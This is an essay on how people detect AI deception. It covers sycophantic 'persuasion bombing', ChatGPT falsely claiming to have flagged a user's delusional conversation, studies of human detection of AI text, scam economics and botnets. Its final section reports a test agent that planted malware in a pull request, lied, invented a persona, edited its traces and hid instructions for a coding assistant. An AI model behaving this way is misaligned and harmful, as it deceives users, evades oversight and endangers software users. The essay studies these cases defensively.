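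When a consultant first challenged a recommendation, GPT-4 typically gave more statistics to support it. If the consultant persisted, GPT-4 apologised, praised the consultant's judgement and promised to be more careful, but didn't change its conclusion. After further challenges, it combined all of these responses with claims about its own reliability and references to what "we" had established. Kellogg and colleagues call this "persuasion bombing". An apology followed by the same answer is especially misleading, because a person who apologises has usually reconsidered.

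The researchers classified what GPT-4 wrote, which doesn't show how many consultants it wrongly convinced. Stephen Downes, a writer on educational technology, objects that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. If it didn't, GPT-4 may have done no worse by defending its first answer than by changing it. Questioning GPT-4 was still a poor check, because the extra statistics came from the system whose statistics the consultants doubted. Kellogg and colleagues advise people to check facts outside the chat.

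Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter living near Toronto, did this only after three weeks. While talking to ChatGPT in May 2025, he came to believe he had discovered a mathematical formula that could bring down the internet and power a levitation beam. According to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, he spent 300 hours on the conversations over 21 days and had no history of mental illness. He always knew he was talking to a program. He also had doubts and asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him each time.

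If these 50 checks had been independent, each with only a 10 per cent chance of an honest answer, the chance of at least one honest answer would have been over 99 per cent. They weren't independent, because ChatGPT wrote every answer as the continuation of a conversation in which the formula worked. Its training had probably also favoured encouraging answers, because people like them.

ChatGPT's behavior was also visibly odd. Brooks and ChatGPT had named the theory "chronoarithmics". Futurism recounts that when he accidentally typed "chromoarithmics", ChatGPT adopted the new name without comment. A human colleague who believed that the theory threatened the world would probably have asked about the change. Nolan (2025), in the Chinese edition of *Fortune*, reports a more serious falsehood. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the conversations and found that ChatGPT had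 repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI.

Brooks sent warnings to everyone he could think of. When nobody answered, he began to lose confidence, according to Michigan Public (2026). He then described the discovery to Google's chatbot Gemini, which eventually told him it wasn't possible. When he confronted ChatGPT with this, it admitted that none of it was real. Gemini's advantage was that it hadn't spent three weeks agreeing with him, not that it was more intelligent.

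A second chatbot can't be relied on to correct a user's delusions. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes a test in which Grok and Gemini encouraged an invented user's delusions, while Claude and a newer version of ChatGPT did not. Gemini, which had helped Brooks, did worse in that test than the newer version of the chatbot that had misled him.

Nobody knows how common such cases are. Newspapers hear about them from people who recovered, or from the families of people who didn't. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would have been more than half a million people. But some of them would have been ill without ChatGPT, and an elaborate false belief in an otherwise healthy person might not count as either.

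OpenAI's estimate for signs of unusual emotional attachment to ChatGPT was about twice as high, at 0.15 per cent. People can become attached to a chatbot without mistaking it for a person, as Weizenbaum's secretary did with ELIZA. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Michigan Public describes a man called James who believed that he had to rescue his chatbot. Telling him it was a machine would have been useless, because he already knew that and believed the machine needed him.

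### When trust is reasonable

Brooks's formula was so absurd that an outsider could reject it at once. But users of a system that is nearly always right have a good reason to stop checking it.

Suppose Anna gives up on pilots and takes her gardening questions to an openly artificial assistant. Checking an answer takes her 5 minutes, and acting on a wrong one loses her 200. If one answer in ten is wrong, she loses an average of 20 minutes per unchecked answer, so she should check them all. If one in a hundred is wrong, she loses only 2 minutes per unchecked answer, so she should check none. Provided that her checks always work, over 1,000 questions she would end up with ten false beliefs from the more accurate assistant and none from the less accurate one.

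Anna is still better off with the better assistant, because she loses 2,000 minutes to its mistakes instead of 5,000 to checking. So missed errors don't by themselves show that people trust too much, and reminding Anna that she is using a machine wouldn't change the calculation.

In practice people may stop checking sooner than they should. VentureBeat reports a study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters who used AI to choose among applicants became lazy and did worse than they would have without it. He called this "falling asleep at the wheel". Levine's students with the invented references had also stopped checking too soon.

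The sum also assumes that errors are random. Somebody who wants to deceive Anna can have the assistant answer 999 questions honestly and lie about the one that matters. Its record would be excellent, and she would have no more reason to check that answer than any other. The pilot also first earned her trust by giving good advice about roses.

The usual reply is that people already depend on experts they can't check. Few patients could verify a diagnosis, and hardly anyone inspects the calculations behind a bridge. The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in 2001 how a novice can choose between experts, and listed five kinds of evidence: how each handles the other's arguments, whether further experts agree, what those who assess experts think, whether an expert has an interest in the answer, and how often the expert has been right before. A novice can use all five without understanding the subject.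 Societies have also created licences, audits, professional exams and the right to sue, based on such evidence.

Much of this carries over to machines, and some of it works better. An examiner can put the same question to a model a thousand times, or test it on ten thousand old cases in an afternoon, which would be impractical with a doctor. But agreement between models is weaker evidence when they were trained on much the same text. A doctor's mistaken belief misleads the patients of one practice, while the same error in a model may mislead everyone who asks. A model's track record also doesn't reveal instructions that apply only to one subject or one kind of customer.

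The reply therefore works best for unintended errors, which outside testing can find. It works against deliberate deception only if someone can see what the operator told the system to do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results suggest that users would use this information, but they also point out that an operator can lie about the system's purpose. An auditor would therefore have to check it, because users like Anna can't.

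### Where exposure does work

Exposure should help most when the relationship itself is the deception. A man who sends money to a woman he hopes to marry has no reason to continue once he accepts that there is no woman, however persuasive the letters were. The same is true of the Ashley Madison customers who paid to write back to women who didn't exist. Readers of r/ChangeMyView could still weigh the trauma counsellor's arguments after learning that a model wrote them, but they could no longer treat her claimed experience as evidence.

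Such a victim doesn't need to identify the machine. Learning that the person isn't real is enough, as with Anna's wrong guess about a human fraudster. Exposing the false identity can therefore still help when scam operations combine people and machines. If the victim learned only that an AI wrote the messages, the scammer might explain that he was busy and had help with his English.

There is little direct evidence on this question. In the week-long WhatsApp experiment, participants learnt that one partner was an AI only after they had decided whether to install the app it recommended. Researchers could repeat the experiment, tell half of the participants on the sixth day that this partner is an AI, and have it ask everyone to install the app on the seventh. Those who had been told would almost certainly agree less often, though some might still install the app because it looked useful.

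Real victims have more to lose than study participants by believing a warning about their correspondent. Someone who has sent savings to a fiancée must accept losing both the money and the fiancée, and the correspondent will explain why the warning is wrong. Gressel's participants had only chatted for a week and had sent no money, yet they accepted a one-line excuse for a forgotten name. It is much easier for a bank to convince a customer before the first transfer than for a relative to do so after the tenth.

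## Can people learn the signs faster than the signs disappear?

The last step of the hopeful argument requires people to learn the signs of a machine while machines still show them. People can learn these signs, and a few learn them very well. But they seem to need feedback when they guess wrong, and Anna got none in her correspondence with the pilot.

### Practice with the answers

In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 17 pairs of passages to 254 Czech speakers, most of them young and well educated. Each passage was about 100 words long. Both passages in a pair continued the same text, but one was written by a person and the other by GPT-4o. Participants who were told the right answer after each pair chose correctly 65.1 per cent of the time, and those who were told only at the end did so 55.4 per cent of the time, compared with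 the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

The 65 per cent includes the early pairs, before people had learnt much. The odds of a correct answer rose by about 5 per cent with each pair, which would take someone who started at 55 per cent to roughly 75 per cent by the end. The participants who had to wait didn't improve at all. They were also least accurate, and worse than chance, when they felt most sure. When participants who saw the answers felt confident, they had good reason to.

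This is a large gain for a single sitting, but Milička and colleagues tested one model on one day, so the result doesn't show whether the skill would last a month or carry over to a new model. How often people used language models made no difference, as in the typed Turing tests, although people more familiar with AI tended to do better in the speech test.

Older experiments suggest that a new model can undo much of what people have learnt. Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Real or Fake Text?*, had university students read passages one sentence at a time and say when a machine had taken over from the human author. Most of the machine text came from GPT-2. One class got a fixed amount of extra credit for half an hour of play, and its scores didn't improve with practice (a correlation of −0.06). The other class got a guide to typical machine errors and earned credit according to its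 scores, and it did improve (0.42). Either the guide or the incentive could explain the improvement. Students who said they had read the guide scored higher, but keener students were probably more likely to read it.

Some of the errors were easy to check. If a recipe step called for cream that wasn't in the ingredients, a machine had probably written it. But players found the larger version of GPT-2 harder to detect than the smaller one. Dugan and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment by Clark and colleagues in which people trained to recognise GPT-3's writing were right only about 55 per cent of the time. In 2023 Kimberly Mai and colleagues played real and artificial voices to 529 people, who spotted the artificial ones 73 per cent of the time. Hearing examples of artificial speech beforehand helped only slightly.

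### Readers who learnt at work

The best readers in any of these studies weren't given the correct answers during the experiment. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired people to judge 300 English non-fiction articles. Half came from newspapers and magazines, and language models wrote the other half using the same headlines. The majority vote of five expert readers was wrong on one article. Four other readers, who rarely used language models or didn't use them for writing, judged only the first 60 articles. They identified 57 per cent of the machine-written articles, but also mistook about half of the human-written ones for machine-written.

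The five experts were editors, writers and a language teacher who used language models every day or every week. At work, they had probably seen a lot of text they knew was AI-written, since anyone who asks ChatGPT for a draft and then edits it knows where the draft came from. That may be why their kind of use helped, although frequent use in general made no difference to the Czech participants.

But this kind of work isn't enough. After finding one excellent reader among their first five, Russell and colleagues tried ten more freelancers with a similar background, and only four passed the entrance tests. They wanted to know how good people can get, so we can't infer from their results how good most frequent users are. The first batch of articles also served as an entrance test, so the experts' scores on it are high partly because they were selected for doing well, and the four later batches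 are a fairer test.

The vote also hides some failures by individual experts, who were right about 91 per cent of the time. Five independent readers with that accuracy would make about two mistakes in 300 by majority vote, so a panel can be nearly perfect without nearly perfect readers. The table gives the share of machine articles that each expert caught in four of the five batches.

| Expert | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-pro | o1-pro, told which signs to avoid |
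|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 100% | 97% | 90% |
| 2 | 97% | 80% | 90% | 87% |
| 3 | 87% | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| 4 | 90% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% |

For most of the experts, the skill carried over to new systems. Three experts who hadn't used Claude caught nearly all of its articles. Three of the five also did at least as well against o1-pro, a more advanced OpenAI model released during the study, as they had against GPT-4o. For the last column, the researchers paid the experts to list the signs they looked for, then told o1-pro to avoid those signs. This hardly affected four of the experts, who evidently noticed signs that they couldn't write down or that the model couldn't avoid.

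Expert 2 had relied on words that OpenAI's models overuse. Claude overuses different words, and Expert 2 missed a fifth of its articles and wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the human articles in that batch. Expert 3 had passed the entrance test with the minimum score, 54 out of 60, and then judged all 60 articles in the Claude batch correctly. But o1-pro used contractions and slang, which Expert 3 took as signs of a human writer. Nobody told Expert 3 that this rule was failing, and it failed on all 30 machine articles in the last batch.

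So expertise can last longer than any single sign, but experts can't easily tell when theirs has stopped working. The newest system here dates from December 2024, so it's unclear whether the same readers would recognise the models of 2026. They were also paid two dollars per article and spent at least five minutes on each, which is more attention than most people give to a stranger's post.

Even most of these experts missed an obvious sign. More than 60 per cent of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude mentioned somebody called Emily or Sarah, but only one of the five experts noticed the names.

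### Five minutes on faces

Researchers have tried to teach people specific faults in generated faces. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave people a lesson of about five minutes. It pointed out flaws in six generated faces, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or hair that met the skin oddly, then let people practise on up to 20 faces and see the answers. The test mixed photographs of real people with new faces from StyleGAN3, a program from 2021.

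Without the lesson, ordinary people identified 31 per cent of the generated faces as fake. A separate group who had taken the lesson identified 51 per cent. For *super-recognisers*, people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, the figures were 41 and 64 per cent.

As in the speech test, some of the improvement from 31 to 51 per cent may just reflect greater suspicion. Gray and colleagues therefore also measured *sensitivity*, or how well people could tell real faces from generated ones, regardless of how readily they called faces fake. For ordinary people who had taken the lesson, sensitivity was no better than chance, so they called real faces fake about as often as generated ones.

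The lesson still helped them, because without it people did worse than chance. Generated faces tend to be close to the average, which makes them seem familiar, and the untrained groups found them more realistic than real faces. The lesson removed this illusion but didn't give ordinary people a usable skill. When they saw a real and a generated face side by side, they picked the fake 48 per cent of the time with the lesson and 42 per cent without it. Super-recognisers improved from 54 to 64 per cent, which is a modest ability.

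Training like this stops working when the fault disappears. Gray and colleagues describe two experiments with *morphs*, passport-style images that blend two people's faces. Robertson and colleagues left blurred hair and jawlines in the images, and teaching people to look for them helped. Kramer and colleagues removed those flaws and taught people subtler signs, such as unusually smooth skin, but found no benefit. Gray and colleagues expect the gains from their own lesson to shrink too as generators improve. They didn't retest people later, but they cite another course whose effect lasted at least 20 days, so people may remember a sign for longer than it stays useful.

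### Learning the wrong signs

People who haven't been taught the signs make up their own rules, and many of these are wrong. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2023), Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman asked people to judge job applications, dating profiles and the profiles of Airbnb hosts. According to a summary by Milička and colleagues, only some of the features that people relied on did indicate a machine. People tended to trust text that used "I", contractions and details about family life, all of which a language model can easily supply. The pilot, for example, wrote to Anna in the first person about his brother. Jakesch and colleagues showed that text generated to fit these rules could seem more human than text written by people.

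The Czech participants tended to assume that a person had written the more readable passage in each pair, but they found the machine's passage easier to read in about 70 per cent of pairs. Anyone who always made this assumption would have been right only about 30 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Participants who saw the answers learnt to rely on it less, though they didn't give it up entirely.

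People disagree about whether a given sign points to a human or a machine. The inexperienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study believed that people were more likely than machines to write grammatical sentences, but people make more grammatical mistakes. Some American middle-school pupils assumed the opposite, with unfortunate results for their classmates.

*Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026) presents a game designed for a summer camp. Three pupils chatted under code names with three bots, each of which impersonated one of them using details such as the pupil's hobby and favourite animal. After each 100-second round, the pupils voted on whom to throw out. The paper describes voting out classmates for correct spelling, capital letters and grammar as a common mistake, but gives no count. In interviews, one pupil said that kids don't use grammar when they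 type. Another admitted to voting out two humans in the first game, one of them for "talking like an AI".

The pupils' rule was probably right on average, since the bots did write more correctly than most of the children. It failed because some children also write correctly, and a sign like this can be unfair to the same children every time. It is also easy to defeat by having the bots make typos, as one pupil suggested when the researchers asked how to make them more convincing.

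People can also overlook a sign that works. *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which players question two AI agents about an incident such as a stolen password, knowing that both are machines and that exactly one of them may lie. In 415 completed games in Italian, players picked the liar 56.6 per cent of the time, a little better than guessing. The lying agent tended to be briefer, vaguer and less helpful than the honest one, and a simple rule based on these differences was right 75.6 per cent of the time. If the researchers found the rule by studying the same games, it would probably do worse on new ones, but the gap is large enough to suggest that players could have learnt to spot the liar more often. However, an operator who read the paper could weaken these signs by telling the lying agent to be more helpful.

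### What false alarms cost

Any rule for spotting machines will sometimes flag a person, and when machines are rare, these false alarms can outnumber the correct ones. Over all five batches, the experts in Russell and colleagues' study, working individually, caught about 87 per cent of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged about 6 per cent of the human ones. Half of the articles in the study were machine-written. If only one in 20 were, slightly more than half of an expert's accusations would be false, as would about 19 in 20 of an inexperienced reader's.

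If a teacher with the experts' rate of false alarms read 30 essays, all written by honest students, the teacher would wrongly accuse one or two of them. A teacher with the inexperienced readers' rate would accuse about 15 and feel nearly as sure, because those readers rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 and the experts at 4.4. Knowing their subject doesn't help teachers much. Milička and colleagues describe a study by Fleckenstein and colleagues in which novice teachers couldn't tell students' English essays from a machine's. Experienced teachers did slightly better with good essays but failed with weak ones, perhaps because they didn't expect a machine to write badly. Both groups were overconfident.

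A panel greatly reduces false alarms. The five experts' majority vote flagged none of the 150 human-written articles, so its true rate of false alarms is unlikely to exceed about 2 per cent. A university could convene a panel before punishing a student, but Anna can't do that each time a stranger writes to her.

How many false alarms are worth accepting depends on what people do with their suspicion. If Anna only asks the pilot another question, a false alarm does her little harm. Refusing to send him money also does her little harm, and may save her a lot. But if she stops writing to him and he is real, they each lose a friend.

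She would also never find out that she had been wrong. The man on Reddit whose match took him for a bot knew about the mistake (if he was telling the truth), but the woman who had stopped replying didn't. She may think she caught a bot and apply the same rule to the next man. In the Czech experiment, by contrast, people dropped bad rules because the answers showed that the rules were wrong. In ordinary life, people may become more confident in a rule because they act on it and never hear from those it wrongly excludes.

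People can also become suspicious of real evidence. Clark and Lewandowsky found, with their invented official, that warning viewers a video was fake made them less likely to believe it even when it was real. Someone who has taken a bribe can exploit this by claiming that a genuine recording is a deepfake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the *liar's dividend*, and it grows as the public learns how good the fakes are. Teaching people about fakes can therefore protect them from one form of content deception while making them more vulnerable to another, in which a person denies the truth.

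### A race between learning and repair

A toy model can show what it would take for learning to win. Its numbers are invented, and it describes a single tell that people begin to learn about at the moment when developers begin to remove it. After *t* months, the share of people who know the tell is

K(t) = 1 − e^(−t/τ),

where τ (tau) sets how slowly the news spreads. After τ months, 63 per cent of people know. The share of systems that still show the tell is

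P(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where *h* is its half-life, the time in which half of the remaining systems lose it. A person is protected only if they know the tell *and* the system they meet still shows it, so the share of encounters in which people are protected is K × P. This starts at zero, because nobody knows the tell yet, and ends at zero, because no system shows it any more. In between it reaches a peak.

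| τ (months) | h (months) | Highest protection | Reached after | Total protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 20% | 6.5 months | 3.6 months |
| 6 | 24 | 61% | 11.5 months | 29.5 months |
| 6 | 3 | 20% | 3.3 months | 1.8 months |

The last column is the total protection over the life of the tell. In the first row, that total equals full protection for everyone for 3.6 months and none afterwards.

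The height of the peak depends only on the ratio of τ to *h*. From the first row to the third, people learn twice as fast and developers repair the fault twice as fast, so the peak stays at 20 per cent but the total protection is halved. The two speeds probably aren't independent, because the public learns about a tell from the same publicity that alerts developers to it, as may have happened with "delve". A campaign to spread the news faster could therefore achieve nothing, or do harm, if it speeds up the repair by as much or more. It would help most with faults that developers already know about and can't easily remove.

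Knowing an old tell can also mislead people. In the first row, 63 per cent of people know the tell after a year, but only 25 per cent of systems still show it. So in 47 per cent of encounters, someone who knows the tell meets a system without it, and may conclude that they are talking to a person.

Real signs have lasted for very different lengths of time. Failure to blink became unreliable as a sign within weeks, while excessive agreement has remained one for years. Nobody seems to have measured τ for any of these signs. The model's assumptions matter at least as much as its numbers.

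The model assumes one tell at a time. If a system had three independent tells, each protecting people in 20 per cent of encounters, the model's peak, at least one would protect them in 49 per cent. The tells probably wouldn't be independent, because people who know one tend to know the others, and a better system may remove several at once. But new systems also bring new faults, so new tells may keep appearing as old ones disappear.

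It also assumes that people lack the general suspicion that *Always Account for Adaptation* predicts. Such suspicion doesn't go away when developers fix a fault.

Lastly, it assumes that nobody builds lasting expertise, so everyone starts from nothing with each new tell. Russell and colleagues' experts are the best evidence against this, since four of the five could recognise text from a model they had never seen. If many people became as skilled, K would start well above zero each time. But such expertise was uncommon even among people who edit machine text for a living.

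Two further simplifications make the model too optimistic. It assumes that everyone who knows a tell will notice it and draw the right conclusion, which Anna's experience with the funeral contradicts. It also pairs people with systems at random, whereas a fraudster would look for people who don't know the tell.

### What colour is the wall?

The middle-school pupils may have found a way to spot bots that doesn't depend on learning new signs as old ones disappear. The share of their votes that went to bots rose from 79.3 per cent on the first day to 86.7 per cent on the second, even though the bots then had more information about each pupil and copied the pupils' writing more closely.

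These figures are less impressive than they look. With three bots among the five other players, a pupil guessing at random in the first round would have been right 60 per cent of the time, and each pupil could easily recognise the bot that was pretending to be them. In a simple comparison of the two days, the pupils' improvement could have been due to chance (p = 0.10), though a fuller analysis of 215 votes found clearer evidence that they improved. Schumacher and colleagues also had two researchers judge the full transcripts. The two researchers were about 92 per cent accurate on both days, so the second day's bots don't seem to have been easier to spot.

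The biggest change was in how the pupils played. Messages that used something the bots couldn't know rose from 3 to 15 per cent of the total, and messages that coordinated votes rose from 13 to 24 per cent, while random chatter fell from 38 to 9 per cent. One pupil asked what colour the wall was. The same pupil asked how many people were in the chat, because the bots would answer six and the children knew there were only three. Another pupil told everyone not to answer questions, which exposed any player who did.

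Better grammar or more convincing typos wouldn't help a bot answer the question about the wall. The question tests whether the other party is in the room, so it would work just as well on a much more capable model that had no camera. The undergraduates in the typed Turing tests had a similar advantage when they asked about their own campus, but it was weaker because an operator can put facts about a campus into a prompt.

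The method depends on sharing something with the other party that a machine can't look up or guess, and people who meet online often have nothing like that. It is most useful when a machine impersonates someone they already know. A daughter who calls to ask for money can show who she is by saying what her mother gave her for lunch on Sunday, as long as she hasn't posted a photo of it. Anna has never met the pilot in person, so she has no shared memory of that sort to ask about. She could ask him to mail her a cutting from one of his roses, which a language model can't do unaided, but someone running the model could buy a rose and send it.

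## Is it enough that most people notice?

Suppose the public learns the signs well, and 95 of every 100 people who get letters like the pilot's realise that something is wrong. Whether that is enough depends on the harm. A fraudster makes money from the few who don't notice, and the other 95 protect only themselves unless they tell somebody. But if someone tries to slip malicious code into a program that thousands of people use, one careful reader who spots it may be enough to protect everybody else.

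### Five in a hundred

If a machine contacts 100,000 people and 95 per cent of them notice its mistakes, 5,000 don't. If a public campaign then raises that share to 98 per cent, only 2,000 people miss them, a reduction of three-fifths. But the operator can get back to 5,000 by contacting 250,000 people instead.

Those extra 150,000 contacts are a serious obstacle when a person writes the messages. At 100 new conversations a day, they would take 1,500 working days. With a language model, they require only more computing time, which would cost $3,000 at a hypothetical price of two cents per opening exchange. If the share of people who noticed kept rising, the operator would eventually run out of people to contact. At 99.99 per cent, it would take 50 million contacts to find 5,000 people who didn't notice.

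Repetition also favours the fraudster, who has to fool Anna only once, just as she had to notice only one of the pilot's mistakes. If 20 machines approach her and she has a 95 per cent chance of recognising each, the chance that at least one fools her is 64 per cent. This calculation again assumes that the attempts are independent. Some people are probably much easier to fool than others, in which case most people would recognise all 20 machines and a few would be fooled by several.

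### Why a fraudster might want to be obvious

In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) considers emails that promise strangers a share of a hidden fortune. In an online collection of these emails, 51 per cent mentioned Nigeria and another 34 per cent mentioned a different West African country. Many readers associate Nigeria with this fraud, and scammers who invent corrupt officials and secret deposit boxes could just as easily claim to be in Portugal.

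Herley argues that sending the email costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long correspondence that takes labour. That labour is wasted on people who write back and forth for a while and then realise it is a scam. An absurd email puts most of them off at the start, so the few who still answer are unusually likely to pay.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fraudster can send either of two emails to a million people. Each person who pays brings in $2,000. Each person who replies but never pays costs the fraudster $20 if a worker handles the conversation, or 20 cents if a language model does.

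| Email | Replies | People who pay | Profit at $20 per wasted conversation | Profit at 20 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absurd | 500 | 25 | $40,500 | $49,905 |
| Plausible | 10,000 | 50 | −$99,000 | $98,010 |

With human labour, the plausible email finds twice as many victims and still loses money.

Herley proposed a model but didn't compare the profits of real scam emails. Fraudsters may just copy letters that have worked before, and any collection of known scams tends to contain the obvious ones. If he is right, though, a high detection rate doesn't show that a fraud is failing, because the fraudster may want most people to notice.

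An inhuman mistake could serve the same purpose. In a scam for money, a target who leaves when the system mentions a dead brother as if he were alive saves the operator further effort. A target who accepts an excuse, as Gressel's participants did when the model forgot a name, has shown she is easy to reassure. Nobody has shown that operators leave mistakes in deliberately, but they may have less reason to remove them than one would expect.

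### What cheap conversation changes

The result is reversed in the last column of the table, where a wasted conversation costs 20 cents and the plausible email earns about twice as much as the absurd one. A fraudster with a language model would therefore have a reason to stop mentioning Nigeria, and the public would lose a warning sign it has known for decades.

Cheap conversation also weakens a protection that people get from each other. Suppose a fraudster gains *G* from each target who pays and loses *C* on each one who doesn't. Herley shows that attacking everyone is profitable only if more than C/(G + C) of people would pay. With the numbers above, this threshold is about 1 in 100 when a conversation costs $20. Below it, a fraudster who can't tell good targets from bad ones loses money and gives up, so even people who would never notice anything are safe, which Herley describes as a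 free ride.

Public education can therefore protect people who learn nothing from it, much as vaccination protects the unvaccinated. The effect can be large even if the fraudster has some ability to pick targets. In one of Herley's examples, when the share of people who would pay falls tenfold, the share whom the fraudster successfully attacks falls a thousandfold. But when a conversation costs 20 cents, the threshold is only about 1 in 10,000, so education has to reach almost everyone before the fraud becomes unprofitable.

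Fraudsters have costs beyond conversation, since moving stolen money usually takes people. The scam workers Gressel's team interviewed also said trafficked labour was still cheaper than a model.

Herley also suggests that people could waste fraudsters' time by pretending to be promising targets, which some already did by hand for fun. In November 2024 the British phone company O2 introduced Daisy, an AI system with the voice of an elderly woman, and reported that it had kept fraudsters on the phone for up to 40 minutes. A call that long is expensive for a gang that employs human callers, but it costs very little if the caller is also a machine.

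### How soon would somebody report it?

People who notice can protect others by reporting it. If 95 per cent notice and 1 per cent of those report it, the first report comes after about 105 contacts on average, by which time the machine has fooled about five people. If the platform then closed the account immediately and the operator gave up, there would be about five victims instead of 5,000.

A persistent operator can open another account. Fooling 5,000 people at five per account would take about 950 accounts. Many platforms ask for a phone number, but traders sell access to numbers for verification. University of Cambridge researchers reported in December 2025 that verifying a fake account cost about $0.26 on average with an American number and $4.93 with a Japanese one, so 950 accounts would cost roughly $250 or $4,700. The difference suggests that a country's rules on selling phone numbers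 can make replacement accounts much more expensive, though $4,700 wouldn't stop a profitable fraud.

A platform can't safely close an account after one report, because anyone who disliked a real retired pilot could then silence him. If it waits for ten reports, each fake account reaches about 1,050 people and fools about 53. A machine that contacts 10,000 people a day fools another 500 for every day that nobody reads the reports. In a slow deception like the fake pilot's, an operator could start thousands of correspondences in the same week, and all of them would be well under way before anybody noticed.

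Reports do much more good if a single one can lead to many accounts.

### The accounts that posted refusals

In 2023, one kind of slip exposed more than a thousand accounts on Twitter (now X). Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched for tweets containing "as an AI language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when refusing a request. They credit two Twitter users with inspiring the idea. The search found 9,112 accounts, but in a sample of 100, about three-quarters probably belonged to people sharing something ChatGPT had written.

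Some of the others kept linking to the same three dubious websites. Yang and Menczer found 1,140 such accounts and named the network "fox8" after one of the sites. The accounts posted stolen selfies, followed each other and promoted cryptocurrency. Among their recent tweets, 1,205 revealed that a language model had written them. In 81 per cent of these, the model apparently refused to write something harmful, and in another 12 per cent it couldn't do what the operator had asked, such as browse Twitter.

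Without the leaks, these accounts would have been very hard to find. Botometer, a widely used tool for detecting automated accounts, rated nearly all of them as human. GPTZero gave even the leaked refusals almost no chance of being machine-written, although it later did well on the transcripts from the typed Turing tests.

A detector from OpenAI looked more promising in a test with equal numbers of bots and people. But when Yang and Menczer tried it on 1,986 randomly chosen accounts, it flagged 815. They examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts, and only a few seemed suspicious. Some accounts had scored highly because they had posted little more than "thank you" or "amen".

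So a few attentive people found accounts that the standard tools couldn't. But the count of 1,140 includes only accounts that had posted the telltale phrase, so it misses any in the same network that never did. Yang and Menczer thought fox8 was probably one of many such networks, and expected operators to start filtering out such phrases, which is easy to do. Finding the accounts protects people only if someone then removes them, and Yang and Menczer don't report whether Twitter did.

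### What developers can see

The company that runs a model can see the instructions it is given, which readers can't. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. Some operators had published the models' refusals by mistake, as fox8 did. OpenAI judged that its models hadn't noticeably increased any of the operations' audiences.

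In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial operation that used Claude to run more than 100 political accounts and to decide when each should comment on, share or like a post. The operator wanted any account accused of being a bot to answer with humour or sarcasm. This was probably a good tactic, since some judges in the Turing tests took ELIZA for human because it seemed sarcastic.

In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports about covert online campaigns. OpenAI could learn about the campaigns from those requests, without any reader catching a mistake.

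This kind of detection misses operators who run a freely available model on private computers, because nobody else sees their instructions. The companies also publish only the operations they catch, so readers can't tell from the reports what share they miss.

### A student and a pull request

One observer can most easily protect many people when the machine needs a particular person's approval. This happened in July 2026 during a test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that evaluates AI models. AISI was testing *agents*, programs that use a language model to carry out many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Their goal was to solve a hacking exercise on a simulated network.

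AISI had left the agents' internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet in 10 of 122 runs. The most serious involved an agent running Anthropic's model Mythos 5. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the agent wrongly concluded that infecting a developer's software would give it control of a computer in the exercise. It opened an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and submitted a *pull request*, or proposed change, to the developer's network scanner. The change contained hidden malware.

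Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, was looking for projects to improve his CV when he spotted the malware and posted a warning, according to NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, a syndicated Reuters story. The agent insisted that the change was harmless. It then created a second account under the name Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany, and used it to agree with the first account and press the maintainer to accept the change.

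Demir began to wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to help evaluate it. This confirmed his suspicion. The maintainer then rejected the change "for security reasons".

Demir told Reuters that he took the AI he was arguing with for a human "because it was clearly lying to me", and that he hadn't thought an AI could lie to real developers. The maintainer's stated reason concerns only the code, and Reuters couldn't reach the maintainer for comment. AISI credits "caution around AI-generated code" among the things that prevented worse outcomes, but it doesn't report that either Demir or the maintainer suspected an AI. On the available evidence, the code was rejected because it was malicious, regardless of who wrote it.

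The deception about identity therefore worked, at least on Demir, but the deception about content failed. He didn't need to spot an inhuman mistake because he could check the code itself. Anna could similarly send a sample of her tap water to a laboratory.

AISI considers the margin between failure and success narrow in several of these cases because the outcome depended on human vigilance. Demir came across the project while trying to get an internship, and the invented engineer made him doubt a correct conclusion. When he challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also hid instructions for the developer's AI coding assistant, which might have followed them without anyone reading them.

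The test conditions limit what the case can show about ordinary use. Anthropic made this point when it called the conditions deliberately permissive and unlike those of its production models, according to Marchandon, Satter and O'Hare in *Comment un étudiant texan a dénoncé une tentative de piratage*.

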